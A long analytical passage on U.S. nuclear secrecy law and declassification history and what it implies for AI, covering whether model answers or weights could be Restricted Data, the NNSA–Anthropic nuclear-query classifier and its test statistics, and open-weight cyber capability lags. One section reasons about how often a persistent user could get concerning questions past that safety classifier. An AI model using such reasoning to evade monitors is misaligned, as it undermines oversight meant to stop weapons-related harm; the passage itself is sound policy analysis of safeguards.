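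AI makes the worry more realistic. A foreign analyst would have needed weeks to compare 25 years of reports on a weapon, and a model can search them in minutes. It is less clear that removing the reports helped, because a foreign intelligence service interested in American weapons would very likely have already kept copies, as would anyone who collects public documents to train AI models.

The Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, found that the office had removed only the links and that the files were still accessible on the same website on 17 August. POGO (2026) then published its own links to the files.

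POGO argues that the removal appears to break the law. One statute requires the office to write an annual report that needs no "safeguarding or dissemination controls", and another requires the Pentagon to post such reports publicly. Senator Elizabeth Warren said that hiding the reports could get soldiers killed. Officials had also removed the reports briefly after the September 2001 attacks, but gave printed copies to news organisations.

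Critics have some reason to suspect other motives, because the department had recently cut the testing office's staff from 126 to 30. The Straits Times noted that it had also blocked a public report on the F-35 fighter earlier in the year. Neither fact proves that the concern about AI was insincere. The larger problem is that the same concern applies to almost any technical document. Under the Atomic Energy Act, officials must at least ask whether a release would create an undue risk, but the Pentagon mentioned no comparable test in its statement for deciding which reports were safe to leave online.

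### Whether a model's answers could be Restricted Data

Removing documents does not affect models that have already learned from them. *AI "Born Secret"?*, by Kylie Zhang and Peter Henderson, argues that the Atomic Energy Act may already allow the government to restrict the models themselves. Henderson teaches computer science and public affairs at Princeton and has a law degree. Zhang was a master's student there when they wrote the paper.

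They start from the born-secret reading of the Act. If a model tells a user how to build a nuclear weapon, its answer may be Restricted Data, and delivering it may be an illegal communication. They think this would probably hold even if the model had assembled the answer entirely from public sources. The government could subpoena the developer to examine the model's answers and ask a court to stop a violation before it happened.

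The argument goes further for open-weight models. A model's weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine its answers. A company that keeps the weights on its own servers can filter what users receive, so perhaps only the unfiltered answers would be secret. If it publishes the weights, anyone can run the model without the filter. Zhang and Henderson suggest that if people could then retrieve nuclear secrets, the weights themselves might be Restricted Data from the moment training put the information in them. They also mention the narrower possibility that only the weights holding the information would be secret.

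### Authors, readers and weights

The definition of Restricted Data does not require a human author, so an AI model's answer could qualify. But only a person or an organisation can commit the offence, so a prosecutor would have to choose between the developer, the firm that runs the model and the user who asked. A user who only reads an answer has disclosed nothing, and acquiring Restricted Data is a crime only with hostile intent. The developer is a more natural defendant, but its staff may never have known that the answer existed.

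The 2018 regulation adds a practical obstacle because it leaves decisions on private information to the Secretary and Deputy Secretary of Energy personally. That was manageable for SILEX, a single process owned by identifiable companies. The two officials could not rule on each answer from a model that millions of people use, though they might classify a whole subject or a whole model at once. On the strict reading, the answers would be secret without any determination, so the government would have to punish people for disclosing secrets it had never identified.

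Some answers would also be wrong, because AI models can write fluent technical nonsense. It is unclear whether a false description of a weapon counts as data about one. If officials declined to act because an answer was false, they would reveal that it was false. They forbid their own staff to make that kind of comment about leaks.

The argument about weights applies even more widely than the one about answers. Developers train large models on text from across the internet. If the open literature contains facts that are still classified, as the Department of Energy warns, many existing models have probably learned some of them. The strictest version of the born-secret reading could therefore make it illegal to share a large share of published models, along with the libraries and web archives that hold the same text. Deleting only the weights that encode these facts would be difficult because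 each fact is usually encoded across many weights, which also affect the model's answers on other subjects.

The department would have a more workable case if it considered what a model adds to public knowledge. Its own criteria include how widely known a fact already is and whether it would significantly help someone develop a weapon. A model that repeats an encyclopedia would pass on both counts, but one that solved a problem the Nth Country team had failed to solve would not, even if all its training text was public.

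### Intent and the *Progressive* precedent

Both disclosure offences depend on state of mind, but the lesser one requires only "reason to believe" that the data will do harm. Zhang and Henderson think this condition may be easy to meet. In the *Progressive* case, Judge Warren seemed to assume it was met once he believed the article could do harm. AI companies have also warned the public about nuclear risks from their own products. In October 2024 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wrote that AI models had come substantially closer to posing real risks in several areas, including nuclear weapons. A prosecutor could cite such statements to show that a company knew what its model might do.

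That would be a weak basis for a conviction. Warren was deciding on a temporary order against a magazine, and a criminal court would need proof beyond reasonable doubt. Giving a general warning about future models is also not the same as believing that particular data will reach someone who means to use them. If courts treated warnings as evidence of guilt, companies would have good reason to stop publishing them. A company that released a model despite having specific test results showing that it disclosed weapon secrets would face a much greater legal risk.

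Zhang and Henderson acknowledge that the *Progressive* decision does not bind other courts. It is even weaker support for their claim about public sources, because Judge Warren believed that Morland's article contained concepts he could not find in print. Warren also had the article in front of him, whereas a judge asked to stop the release of a model would have to rely on a sample of its answers, obtained by government testers whose methods might be secret. Zhang and Henderson's other example is John Aristotle Phillips, whose student paper they say the government classified. *Time* reported the same thing, but other parts of its account appear to have been exaggerated as the story was repeated.

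### Free speech

The constitutional objection to the *Progressive* injunction would apply less certainly to AI. American courts have not settled how far the First Amendment's protection of speech covers what a model writes. The developer did not choose the words, and the user only asked for them. Users may still have a right to receive information, and a researcher who publishes a model's answer in an article is clearly engaging in speech.

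A related question is whether the First Amendment protects published weights. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that it protects computer source code, because programmers use code to exchange ideas. Researchers exchange weights too, but nobody can read a file of weights as a programmer reads code, so a court could reasonably decide either way.

The government would have its best case against a single answer that contained a specific and accurate weapon design, since such an answer contributes little to public debate and could do great harm. It would have much more trouble blocking an entire model, because almost everything a general model can write is lawful, and an order against the model would suppress all of that to stop the tiny part that is unlawful. The government would reply that nobody can withdraw a model after publication. That is a serious argument, but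 like Warren's comparison of the two possible mistakes, it leaves open how likely the harm is.

### The effect on state laws

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill that would have made developers of large models liable for certain catastrophes, including mass deaths from nuclear weapons that a model had helped someone create. The governor vetoed it. Critics had said that national security was a federal matter, and Zhang and Henderson think they may have been right on the legal point. If the Atomic Energy Act already controls nuclear information, federal law may bar states from regulating it at all. They note that the Act has no savings clause, a provision that preserves state powers, covering this subject.

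Their argument is strongest against a state law that told companies which nuclear facts their models could disclose. State officials would have to write their own definition of dangerous information without access to the federal list of secrets, and their definition could conflict with the federal one.

The argument that federal law displaces state law is weaker against a law that makes companies pay for harm. In *Silkwood v. Kerr-McGee* (1984), the Supreme Court held that federal control of nuclear safety did not prevent the family of a worker contaminated with plutonium from seeking punitive damages under state law. SB 1047 imposed both safety duties before a disaster and liability after one. Even if federal law displaced the bill's nuclear provisions, it would not displace those on biological and chemical weapons, because no equivalent of Restricted Data covers those subjects.

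Zhang and Henderson want the federal government to set clear thresholds and tell developers how to test for nuclear secrets. They are most concerned about open-weight models, which nobody can recall once they are released, and AI systems that can do research with software tools and might reconstruct a secret that appears nowhere in their training data. Large companies can arrange private conversations with officials, but smaller developers will need a formal process. They also suggest that if ordinary people can use models that reconstruct nuclear secrets, governments might do better to concentrate on later steps towards a weapon than on information.

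### Why a company cannot grade the answers itself

A company that wants to know whether its model is dangerous faces much the same problem as Morland. Someone has to check the model's answers against the correct ones, which are secret for weapon design. An engineer without a clearance may be unable to tell an accurate answer from a plausible mistake. Hiring a retired weapon designer would not solve this, because the designer is not allowed to reveal which answers are right.

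Testing AI systems for nuclear weapons knowledge could also cause legal trouble. Under the born-secret reading, a company's testers could create Restricted Data by asking questions that lead a system to produce weapons information, just as the Nth Country participants could by designing a weapon. The testers would then have to protect notes they might not be allowed to read. Asking the government to rule on each answer would not solve this, because if officials refused to discuss one answer but discussed another, they could confirm that the first was correct.

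Anthropic has said that evaluating nuclear risks is challenging for "a private company acting alone". The government cannot evaluate them alone either, because the company controls the model and the records of how people use it.

### The NNSA's tests of Claude

In April 2024 Anthropic began a voluntary partnership with the NNSA. For about a year NNSA staff questioned Claude models in a secure environment, looking for answers that might help someone develop nuclear weapons. Neither has published detailed results, so outsiders do not know whether Claude ever gave a seriously dangerous answer.

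The NNSA then drew up a list of indicators that distinguish worrying conversations about weapons from harmless ones about energy, medicine or policy. It prepared the list at a classification level that let Anthropic's staff see it. The company could then learn which kinds of conversation deserved attention without learning the secrets, which avoided some of the difficulty of judging individual answers. Governments similarly told manufacturers which exports to report without explaining every weapon use.

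Anthropic used the list to build a classifier, a separate AI system that sorts conversations much as a spam filter sorts email. Anthropic and the NNSA could not test it on real material because the agency had to protect secrets and the company had to protect its users' privacy. Anthropic instead used examples from the NNSA to generate hundreds of artificial prompts, some concerning and some benign. The NNSA checked whether the classifier's scores matched the intended labels, Anthropic adjusted the system, and they repeated the cycle.

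In August 2025 the company announced the preliminary results:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Concerning prompts that the classifier detected | 94.8% |
| Benign prompts that it wrongly flagged | None |
| All prompts that it labelled correctly | 96.2% |

A miss rate of 5.2 per cent and an overall error rate of 3.8 per cent together imply that nearly three-quarters of the test prompts were concerning. The share is much smaller in real use, where conversations about nuclear subjects are rare and most of the people who have them are presumably students, engineers or readers of the news.

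That difference makes the absence of false alarms less reassuring. If the test used 300 prompts, about 80 of them were benign. A classifier that wrongly flags 1% of benign conversations would still have had about a 45% chance of getting all 80 right. If that classifier examined 100,000 real conversations about nuclear subjects, 100 of them concerning, it would catch about 95 of the 100 but also flag about 1,000 innocent ones, which is more than ten false alarms for every real case.

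The classifier raised some false alarms during a period of tension in the Middle East, when it flagged conversations about nuclear weapons that turned out to be about the news. A second system, which summarised several flagged conversations together, identified them as harmless. The classifier also caught deliberately suspicious requests from Anthropic's own testers, who did not know that the company had switched it on. These requests were better evidence than the artificial prompts because the testers had not written them for the classifier. However, the number of attempts is unstated, and they all came from people at the same company.

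The accuracy figure is also weak evidence of how well the classifier would catch determined adversaries. Anthropic acknowledged that the artificial prompts were clear examples of their kind, and a person with something to hide would try to be less obvious. If the classifier missed 5.2 per cent of concerning questions independently of one another, someone who asked twenty would have about a two-thirds chance of getting at least one past it, but would also almost certainly set it off many times. The classifier is therefore more useful for detecting persistent users, whom the company can investigate or ban, than for guaranteeing that Claude never gives a dangerous answer. At the time of the announcement, it monitored only part of Claude's traffic.

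Zhang and Henderson call safeguards that developers add after training "fairly porous". A classifier added this way offers almost no protection for an open-weight model, because users who run the model on their own computers have no reason to install the classifier.

### Khlaaf's objection

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group that often criticises AI companies, argued in *Wired* magazine in October 2025 that a model depends on its training data. If Claude had never learned secret nuclear material, she argued, its failure to give dangerous answers would not show that the NNSA had asked the right questions. Anthropic replied that it builds such safeguards to prepare for future risks as well as present ones.

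Khlaaf is right about the tests. A good result could mean that the safeguards worked, that the model contained nothing worth protecting, or that the testers missed what it could reveal. Without the NNSA's results, outsiders cannot tell which. But a lack of secret training data does not guarantee that a model will stay safe. The Nth Country team had no secret data either, and it produced a design that officials took seriously. A model that could reason as well as those physicists might do the same, though there would be the same doubts about whether the device would work, and building it would still require nuclear material. The classifier would be most useful then, provided that the NNSA kept its indicators up to date.

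### The order against Anthropic

The partnership's future became uncertain for reasons unrelated to nuclear secrecy. In late February 2026 Anthropic refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of Claude. The company wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or to fire weapons without human involvement. President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, with six months to phase it out, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a "supply chain risk".

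The NNSA was among the agencies affected. In *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*, Salem (2026) quotes a spokesperson who said the Department of Energy was "reviewing all existing contracts and uses of Anthropic technology". The spokesperson did not say whether the nuclear tests would continue. The phase-out would have ended around the beginning of September on the president's timetable, but neither side appears to have announced what happened to the partnership.

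Anthropic can presumably keep running the classifier without the NNSA, since its own staff built it. Testing new models would be harder, because the company would again lack people who know which answers are right. It had planned to share the approach with the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, so that other developers could make similar arrangements with the NNSA. Those arrangements would also be voluntary, and either side could end them during an unrelated dispute.

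## Why some nuclear secrets were lifted and others were kept

American officials have published the chemistry of extracting plutonium from reactor fuel, yet they still withhold details of weapons that the United States never built because they did not work well. Danger therefore cannot be the only reason for their decisions. Five other reasons recur in the record. Other countries may already have the knowledge. Companies or scientists may need it for civilian work. A government may want something from its allies, rivals or voters. Secrecy also costs money, takes time and erodes public trust. Finally, under the Atomic Energy Act, a fact stays secret until somebody acts to declassify it, so some secrets may survive simply because nobody has.

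### Six explanations and seven subjects

The table compares these explanations with what happened to seven subjects. "Yes" means the explanation alone would have led an observer to expect the outcome. The marks are rough judgements. The legal default can only explain why a secret was kept.

| Subject | Outcome | Danger | Known abroad | Civilian demand | Politics | Cost of secrecy | Legal default |
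|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic science | Open by 1953 | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | No |
| Power reactors | Open from 1956 | No | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Magnetic fusion | Open by 1959 | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly | No |
| Centrifuges | Mostly secret | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes | No | Yes |
| Weapon design | Mostly secret | Partly | No | Yes | Partly | No | Yes |
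| Production totals | Mostly secret until about 1990, then open | Partly | No | No | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Stockpile size | Opened and closed repeatedly | No | No | No | Yes | No | Partly |

Politics fits more rows than any of the other five explanations, but it is also the vaguest, since a historian can call almost any decision political afterwards. The others are easier to test because each clearly fails to fit at least one row.

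Reprocessing is the clearest case in which danger does not explain what the AEC kept secret. According to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Restricted Data Declassification Decisions, 1946 to the Present (RDD-7)* (2001), the AEC declassified the subject in three steps. In 1955 it released the costs and some other information about one separation process, and in 1956 it declassified the processing of civilian reactor fuel. In 1957 it also released the chemical processes of its own plants at Hanford and Savannah River, but kept output, operating conditions and certain facts about the material secret. Foreign chemists could then read about methods that the United States used to separate plutonium for bombs.

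Civilian demand explains these steps much better, because engineers expected to use recovered plutonium as fuel in later power reactors. For the same reason, the 1956 action opened the manufacture of some plutonium alloys for civilian use. The AEC widened that permission in 1958 and 1959 but excluded alloys of special interest to the weapons programme. It tried to separate civilian from military plutonium chemistry by intended use because it could not separate them by subject.

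Some old weapon facts have been kept secret. Narath's review group argued in 1997 that a design does not become harmless with age, because a beginner might prefer an early American one. But that argument does not cover designs that failed. In an interview with D'Agostino (2021), Wellerstein said he had received censored papers about a weapons system that the United States never built because it "didn't really work", and he wondered who the government thought was going to build it.

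Knowledge abroad explains much of the early record, but the explanation works better if "known abroad" means "in print". In 1953 the AEC released some methods of chemical analysis because the open literature already covered them fully. This is one of the few entries on the Department of Energy's list that includes a reason. Five countries had tested hydrogen bombs by 1968, but the department did not declassify even the general principle behind them until 1979, after a magazine dispute had made it public. Information that Soviet designers knew and kept secret could still have helped a country that had neither Soviet nor American documents.

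Civilian demand also led the AEC to declassify some facts about military plants. In 1968 it released the nominal power of its older production reactors so that it could discuss how much they could produce of certain isotopes with peaceful uses. It excluded plutonium and tritium from the calculation, although anyone with the power figures could roughly estimate the plutonium output too.

Keeping the plutonium production totals secret had an unintended drawback, because it also meant hiding how much radioactive gas the plants had released. Reactor fuel produces these gases along with plutonium, and they escape when the fuel is processed. An outsider who knew how much gas had escaped could estimate how much plutonium the government had made. For this reason, the AEC's 1971 disclosure of releases from its sites covered only those from 1 March of that year onward. People living near Hanford had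 to wait until 1989 for the Department of Energy to declassify the site's releases from 1944 to 1960, together with its plutonium figures for the same years.

The production totals have stayed public, and a 2012 report in the FAS collection extends the plutonium history to 2009. Successive administrations, however, have at times published the size of the stockpile and at times withheld it. The Energy Department controls the production figures but needs the Defense Department's consent to release the stockpile figure, which may be one reason for the difference.

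Politics explains the secrecy around the stockpile's size better than any of the other explanations. Even when the total was secret, the government released approximate figures that served a purpose. In 1964 it declassified one sentence comparing American and Soviet explosive power with the world's population, for the president to use at a disarmament conference in Geneva. The next year it declassified a statement that the number of warheads on alert in the strategic forces had roughly tripled since 1961. In 1982 it allowed officials to say that the stockpile contained "a few tens of thousands" of weapons.

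Politics can also be a reason to keep a secret. *Loose Talk* (Shapin, 2021), a review of Wellerstein's history, describes the bargain behind British centrifuge work in the 1960s. Britain received secret American data but needed American approval to commercialise the technology. In November 1968 Tony Benn, the British minister of technology, complained in his diary that "we are absolutely tied hand and foot" to the Americans. If the United States had published the data, it would have lost this influence over its allies and helped countries that wanted a bomb. This gave American officials a reason to keep centrifuge technology secret even after European companies had shown there was a market for it.

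### The yearly count of declassification actions

The highest action number for each year on the Department of Energy's list shows roughly how many declassification actions there were that year. The table's rows are decades, and its columns are the last digit of the year. The figures are minimums, since the list may be incomplete.

| Decade | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
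| 1940s | | | | | | | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 7 |
| 1950s | 4 | 1 | 4 | 8 | 2 | 5 | 8 | 11 | 17 | 17 | 77 |
| 1960s | 6 | 7 | 18 | 9 | 7 | 7 | 4 | 12 | 8 | 4 | 82 |
| 1970s | 2 | 9 | 11 | 9 | 8 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 59 |
| 1980s | 0 | 1 | 1 | 8 | 1 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 24 |
| 1990s | 2 | 0 | 6 | 8 | 16 | 6 | 2 | 3 | 14 | 3 | 60 |

The peak in declassification actions in 1958 and 1959 coincided with the second Geneva conference and the AEC's practice of declassifying reactors one at a time. At least nine of the 17 actions in 1958 concerned reactors or fusion. Another was taken to prepare for a nuclear test that United Nations observers were to watch, but the United States never carried out the test. In 1959 the AEC declassified the yields of tests held in Nevada the previous autumn, and combined totals for American, British and Soviet tests, which scientists could use to estimate fallout.

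Politics explains the highest count, 18 actions in 1962, better than the needs of industry do. At least eight of that year's actions concerned nuclear tests, which the United States had resumed in September 1961. Negotiators were then discussing a test ban and disagreed about whether distant instruments could detect underground explosions. In two actions, the AEC released the yields and surrounding rock types of a dozen underground tests. According to the entry for one of these actions, its purpose was to help seismologists study detection.

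The smaller peaks of 1967 and 1972 are harder to connect with a single event. The 1967 actions cover space reactors, weapon materials and the rule on new enrichment methods, and the 1972 actions include centrifuge budgets, laser fusion and several atmospheric tests that the government had never announced.

Sixteen actions in 1994 reflect O'Leary's initiative. The 14 in 1998 coincided with the campaign in Congress for stricter controls, but most came from the review Narath had completed the year before. A year's count can therefore reflect decisions that officials prepared under different political conditions.

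The actions also vary too much in size for the totals to measure openness. In 1956 the AEC took only eight, fewer than half as many as in 1958, but Action 56-6 alone covered civilian power reactors, reprocessing, heavy water production and two methods of enrichment. Action 84-1 released only the fact that there were American nuclear weapons in Britain. Most people probably knew this already, since protesters had been camping outside the Greenham Common air base for more than two years. In 2001, according to the Federation of American Scientists, the department declassified a single fact about how manufacturers make one part of a centrifuge.

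Counting topics instead of actions gives a different history. The Federation's 1994 comparison, based on individual decisions, suggested that the department had released about as much in a year or so as in the previous fifty years. The count of actions is at least 24 for 1993 and 1994 together, compared with at least 257 from 1946 to 1992. Neither method measures what readers could do with the information.

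Declassification actions after 2001 are also hard to count. Pfeiffer (2019), in *Restricted Data Declassification Decisions*, asked the Energy Department for a current edition of the list and all its decision memoranda since January 2002. The public series of memoranda is incomplete, so a fall in known actions could partly reflect poorer records.

### What secrecy costs

Shapin puts the cost of the American classification system at almost $17 billion in 2016. In 2015, officials made 53,425 new classification decisions and marked existing secrets in new documents 52.8 million times, nearly a thousand times for each new decision. These figures cover the whole government, and nuclear secrets account for an unknown share. They suggest why a small secret can be expensive, since staff have to find and protect it in every later document that repeats it.

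Secrecy can also slow the programme it protects. Quist reports that the Manhattan Project's strict separation of its teams significantly delayed the work in at least one case. He also mentions an allegation that it nearly caused a nuclear accident at Oak Ridge, where uranium enrichment staff lacked some of the information they needed. Herbert York, the first director of Livermore, told Wellerstein that Edward Teller favoured openness because he wanted applied science departments across the country to work on nuclear weapons. This argument would support declassifying even weapon design, but officials were willing to accept slower progress in their own programme.

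Much of the harm from secrecy falls on outsiders, and it is hard to measure because it includes inventions that nobody made. The economist Daniel Gross studied the problem in *The Consequences of Invention Secrecy* (2019), using the about 11,000 patent applications that the United States Patent Office placed under secrecy orders during the Second World War. An order stopped the examination of an application and barred the inventor from disclosing the invention or seeking a patent abroad. Most orders covered fields that mattered to the war, such as radar, electronics and synthetic materials, and the office lifted nearly all of them when the war ended.

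Gross estimated the effects of the orders from their uneven spread across firms and technologies. Firms that received orders moved their patenting away from the affected fields, and this shift lasted until at least 1960. The orders also made inventions harder to bring to market and reduced later invention that built on them. But they seem to have kept the technology out of public view, as intended.

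The Patent Office chose fields for secrecy because of their military importance, and military demand for some of them fell sharply after 1945. Firms might have left those fields because of falling demand as well as secrecy, although Gross's comparisons are meant to separate the two effects. The study is most relevant to subjects such as reactors and enrichment, in which private companies wanted to invent, and less relevant to weapon design, which had no civilian market. If a few years of secrecy affected firms for fifteen more, restrictions that last for decades could do more harm, but the harm also depends on how many people would otherwise have worked on the subject.

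### How classifiers weigh benefit and harm

In Quist's account, the law initially gives more weight to the harm from releasing a fact than to the benefit. He reads the law as making Restricted Data secret from the start, so officials weigh only whether to release it. Quist concludes from the 1946 debates that Congress was much more interested in control than in spreading knowledge. He quotes Donald Woodbridge, a former classification officer, who said that the words "born classified" give classifiers "unanswerable authority".

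The weighing also depends on whether the information is a human plan or a fact of nature, a distinction Quist draws. A classifier should usually expect less from hiding a fact of nature than from hiding a plan, because a rival can measure the fact independently. Publishing it also helps every scientist who would otherwise repeat the work.

One of Quist's own examples shows how this reasoning can go wrong. Early in 1940, before the government had any rule on the subject, physicists in the United States agreed among themselves to withhold a measurement of how carbon absorbs neutrons. The measurement indicated that graphite would work well in a reactor. German scientists made similar measurements, got the wrong answer and turned to heavy water, but they never had enough of it for their main experiments. Quist thinks the German effort might have been significantly different if its scientists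 had seen the American result.

This was basic science, and the Germans were capable of measuring it correctly. Even so, when the AEC released the nuclear properties of most materials in 1950, it withheld precise values for reactor graphite. The harm from publication depended on a mistake in a foreign laboratory that the Americans did not know about. The effect of that mistake can be exaggerated, because the German programme also had less money and industrial support than the American one, and somebody might have corrected the mistake. Still, the case shows why a cautious official might hesitate to release a fact that seems easy to discover.

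The physicists also found a way to keep credit for being first while withholding their papers. By June 1940 a committee was reviewing papers on fission, sending the sensitive ones to a limited number of researchers and planning to publish them later with their original dates. Such an arrangement doesn't help historians or residents of a town near a weapons plant, because they need the information itself, and often need it soon.

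### Wellerstein's explanation for lasting secrecy

According to Wellerstein, a document may still be closed because a classification guide requires officials to withhold something in it, or because nobody has reviewed it yet. He sometimes found new information in papers that agencies had not reviewed until he asked for them. Without a request, such papers can stay closed even if everything in them is harmless.

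His explanation for the first kind begins with an official deciding whether to release one technical fact. Releasing it might help some work in physics, though probably not much. In the worst case, it might help a hostile government or a terrorist group get a bomb. The official can reasonably wait a few years, because so little depends on publishing now. In D'Agostino's interview, he says this "isn't bad logic".

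This logic is sensitive to the probability that a release leads to an attack, which nobody knows. Suppose releasing a fact is worth $10,000 to science and a nuclear attack would do $100 billion of damage. If the release has a one in a million chance of leading to an attack, the expected damage is $100,000 and the official should keep the secret. If the chance is one in a hundred million, the expected damage is $1,000 and the official should release the fact. No record of past releases is long enough to distinguish between these two probabilities.

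Waiting is also easier to reverse than publishing. Wellerstein recalls a remark by Lewis Strauss, who chaired the AEC in the 1950s, that a secret once released is released forever. An official who keeps a secret can still release it next year, but the same reasoning will apply then. Thousands of such decisions, each defensible, produce what Wellerstein calls an "incredibly swollen collection of secrets". He thinks the collection as a whole does more harm than any single secret in it, because people assume they cannot know enough to discuss nuclear policy and leave it to a few officials.

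Reviewers often disagree about what to keep secret, even when they follow the same rules. Wellerstein once received two copies of the same classification guide, censored by different reviewers, and could fill some of the gaps in each from the other. Most of the redacted text was dull technical detail. He also found that officials are poor judges of what outsiders already know, since few of them have tried to research the subject from public sources. They may therefore overestimate the danger of releasing information that is already public.

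Better explanations might make the system seem less arbitrary, but officials often cannot give them. Explaining why a fact would help North Korea, for example, might require revealing it. Wellerstein suggests that classifiers instead talk regularly to historians, scientists and people who live near weapons plants, as they did in the 1990s. The classifiers could then learn what outsiders need and might find a way to release part of it.

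Shapin puts more emphasis on the institution. The United States first kept nuclear secrets to preserve its monopoly, then to stay ahead of the Soviet Union and later to hinder terrorists. The reasons changed, but the offices and procedures remained. This account explains the survival of the secrecy system better than it explains particular decisions, because the same offices released most reactor technology in the 1950s and the production totals in the 1990s.

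Wellerstein does not believe that secrecy has made the world much safer. Shapin quotes him as saying that the government could end it tomorrow and the world "would not measurably become more dangerous". That claim goes further than his evidence allows. In the interview with D'Agostino, he accepts that secrecy might slow a weapons programme and give diplomats more time, though this would be hard to prove even if true. The history of the centrifuge suggests that secrecy did slow programmes in some countries for a while.

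His account of single facts also leaves out the largest releases. In 1956 the AEC opened power reactors as a whole field, and the benefit was a new industry and a place in the export market. If officials had considered the same facts one at a time, they might have kept many of them secret. They have mostly reviewed weapon design one fact at a time, which is one reason so little of it has become public.

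### Whether the people in charge matter

According to Wellerstein, about three people drafted the Restricted Data clause, and about seven wrote the guidelines underlying the classification system. Wilson notes that events in those early years could easily have gone differently. These early decisions have been hard to undo because later laws protect them. Under *50 USC 2671*, for instance, the Secretary of Energy may not apply President Clinton's rules on automatic declassification if doing so could release documents that contain Restricted Data. The 1946 default therefore overrides a later policy that would have made old records public without a separate decision.

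Steven Aftergood, who observed the Openness Initiative up close, thinks Wellerstein underrates what a determined official can do. In Secrecy News' *Nuclear Secrecy* (2021), he calls the initiative the biggest break in the history of nuclear secrecy since the Smyth Report. O'Leary removed secrecy several times in three years, although Wellerstein had described it as "sticky". Aftergood concludes that reformers should care more about who leads the department than about how its rules are worded, because officials can ignore a good rule.

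The yearly count supports Aftergood for 1994, but the 14 actions of 1998 came after O'Leary had left. They came out of a review her department had begun, and her successors carried out many of its recommendations. A leader can therefore have a more lasting effect by starting a procedure than by making announcements. But Aftergood concedes that later secretaries were more like her predecessors than like her, and the releases soon became rare again.

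He also observes that advocates of openness wanted different things. Environmentalists asked for records of pollution, laser scientists for fusion research, and arms control groups for stockpile figures. Each group had a reason to keep pressing, and O'Leary's releases largely matched their requests. But much classified technical data had no such advocates. Nearly everyone agreed that some of it was too dangerous to release, and some had so little historical or political interest that nobody asked for it. Both kinds remain secret under the Atomic Energy Act.

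## What the nuclear record implies for hazardous knowledge produced by AI

Nuclear secrecy worked best where rivals also faced other obstacles, such as scarce materials and the years needed to rediscover what the United States withheld. These conditions hold only partly in biology and computer security, where AI systems have already produced hazardous findings.

| Condition | Nuclear weapons | Biology | Computer security |
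|---|---|---|---|
| Scarce materials | Plutonium and enriched uranium | Partly, because most people have to order synthetic DNA | No |
| Few producers | A handful of governments | Many laboratories, though some data are costly to produce | A few companies at first, many people within months |
| Tacit skill | Essential | Still needed in the laboratory | Increasingly supplied by the model |
| One legal authority | Yes, within the United States | No | No |
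| Slow rediscovery | Years, sometimes decades | Unknown | Roughly four to seven months |

### Materials and producers

Biology's nearest equivalent to fissile material is made-to-order DNA. Someone who designs a protein on a computer usually has to buy the matching DNA from a synthesis company, and many of these companies check orders for known hazards. The *Science* paper *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* calls synthesis a "choke point", but it is much easier to get past than the controls on uranium. Some suppliers do not check orders at all, according to eWeek's *‘Up to 100%’ of AI-Crafted Toxins Escape DNA Screens*. The checks also depend on recognising a hazard, which becomes harder as people design proteins unlike any in nature. *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* says that screening may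 keep pandemic agents out of most people's reach for many years, but that better protein design will gradually undermine it.

A cyberattacker needs only a computer, an AI model and some money. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported the cost of one long simulated attack on a company network in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026). A run cost about $85 with a leading closed model and $1.19 with the open-weight model DeepSeek V4-Pro, which got less far.

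Only a few companies train the most capable general models, and most keep the weights to themselves. Knowledge of a new discovery may therefore briefly have as few holders as the bomb had in 1945. Biology is less concentrated, since the *Science* paper's tests used open-source design software. In *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026) argue that it is better to control laboratory data, because computing power and code are widely available but measuring dangerous viruses still takes money and expertise. They point out that two biological models performed worse on virus-related tasks when their developers left viral data out of training. Later training on such data restored some of the lost ability in one of them, so this protection lasts only while outsiders cannot get the data.

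### Skill

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that AI models outperform experts with doctorates on open-ended questions in chemistry and biology and on troubleshooting laboratory work. A model can now give a beginner some of the advice that once came from an experienced colleague. But answering a written question about a failed experiment doesn't require the manual skill and patience needed to repeat it. These tests mostly measure knowledge that people can put into words, which MacKenzie and Spinardi thought documents could already convey.

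In computer security the model can do the work itself. Models attempt AISI's simulated 32-step attack without help, and it would take a human expert about 20 hours. Nobody defends the simulated network, so success there would not guarantee success against a well-run company. Even so, the skill is much easier to spread than a weapon designer's judgement, because anyone can copy a file of published weights, whereas a designer needs years to train a successor.

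### Legal authority

No American law treats dangerous biology or software flaws the way the Atomic Energy Act treats nuclear data. Bloomfield and colleagues note that the main federal biosafety guidelines and the policy on hazardous research bind only institutions that accept government grants, and that much of the private sector therefore follows them voluntarily. DNA suppliers face different rules in different countries, according to *Strengthening global biosecurity for synthetic nucleic acid technology*.

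A stricter American law would still leave foreign developers free to publish. The two open-weight models in AISI's comparison, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, come from Chinese companies. In 1960 the United States could limit the spread of centrifuge designs for a time by asking two allied governments to classify them. To limit the spread of these models, it would now have to persuade the Chinese government, a rival, to restrict some of China's leading companies.

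### How soon others catch up

The gap between closed and open-weight models gives a rough idea of how long a company can keep a capability to itself. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimates that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by four months on average. The estimate is based on an index that combines many tests of general ability.

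For computer security, AISI found a lag of four to five months on separate tasks and just under seven months on the simulated networks. Its internal tests of models released from January to September 2025 had shown a lag of six to ten months. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months* reports Lyptus Research's estimate of 5.7 months. The newest figure, in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, is six to seven months for GLM-5.3 in October 2026, so the lag may have stopped shrinking.

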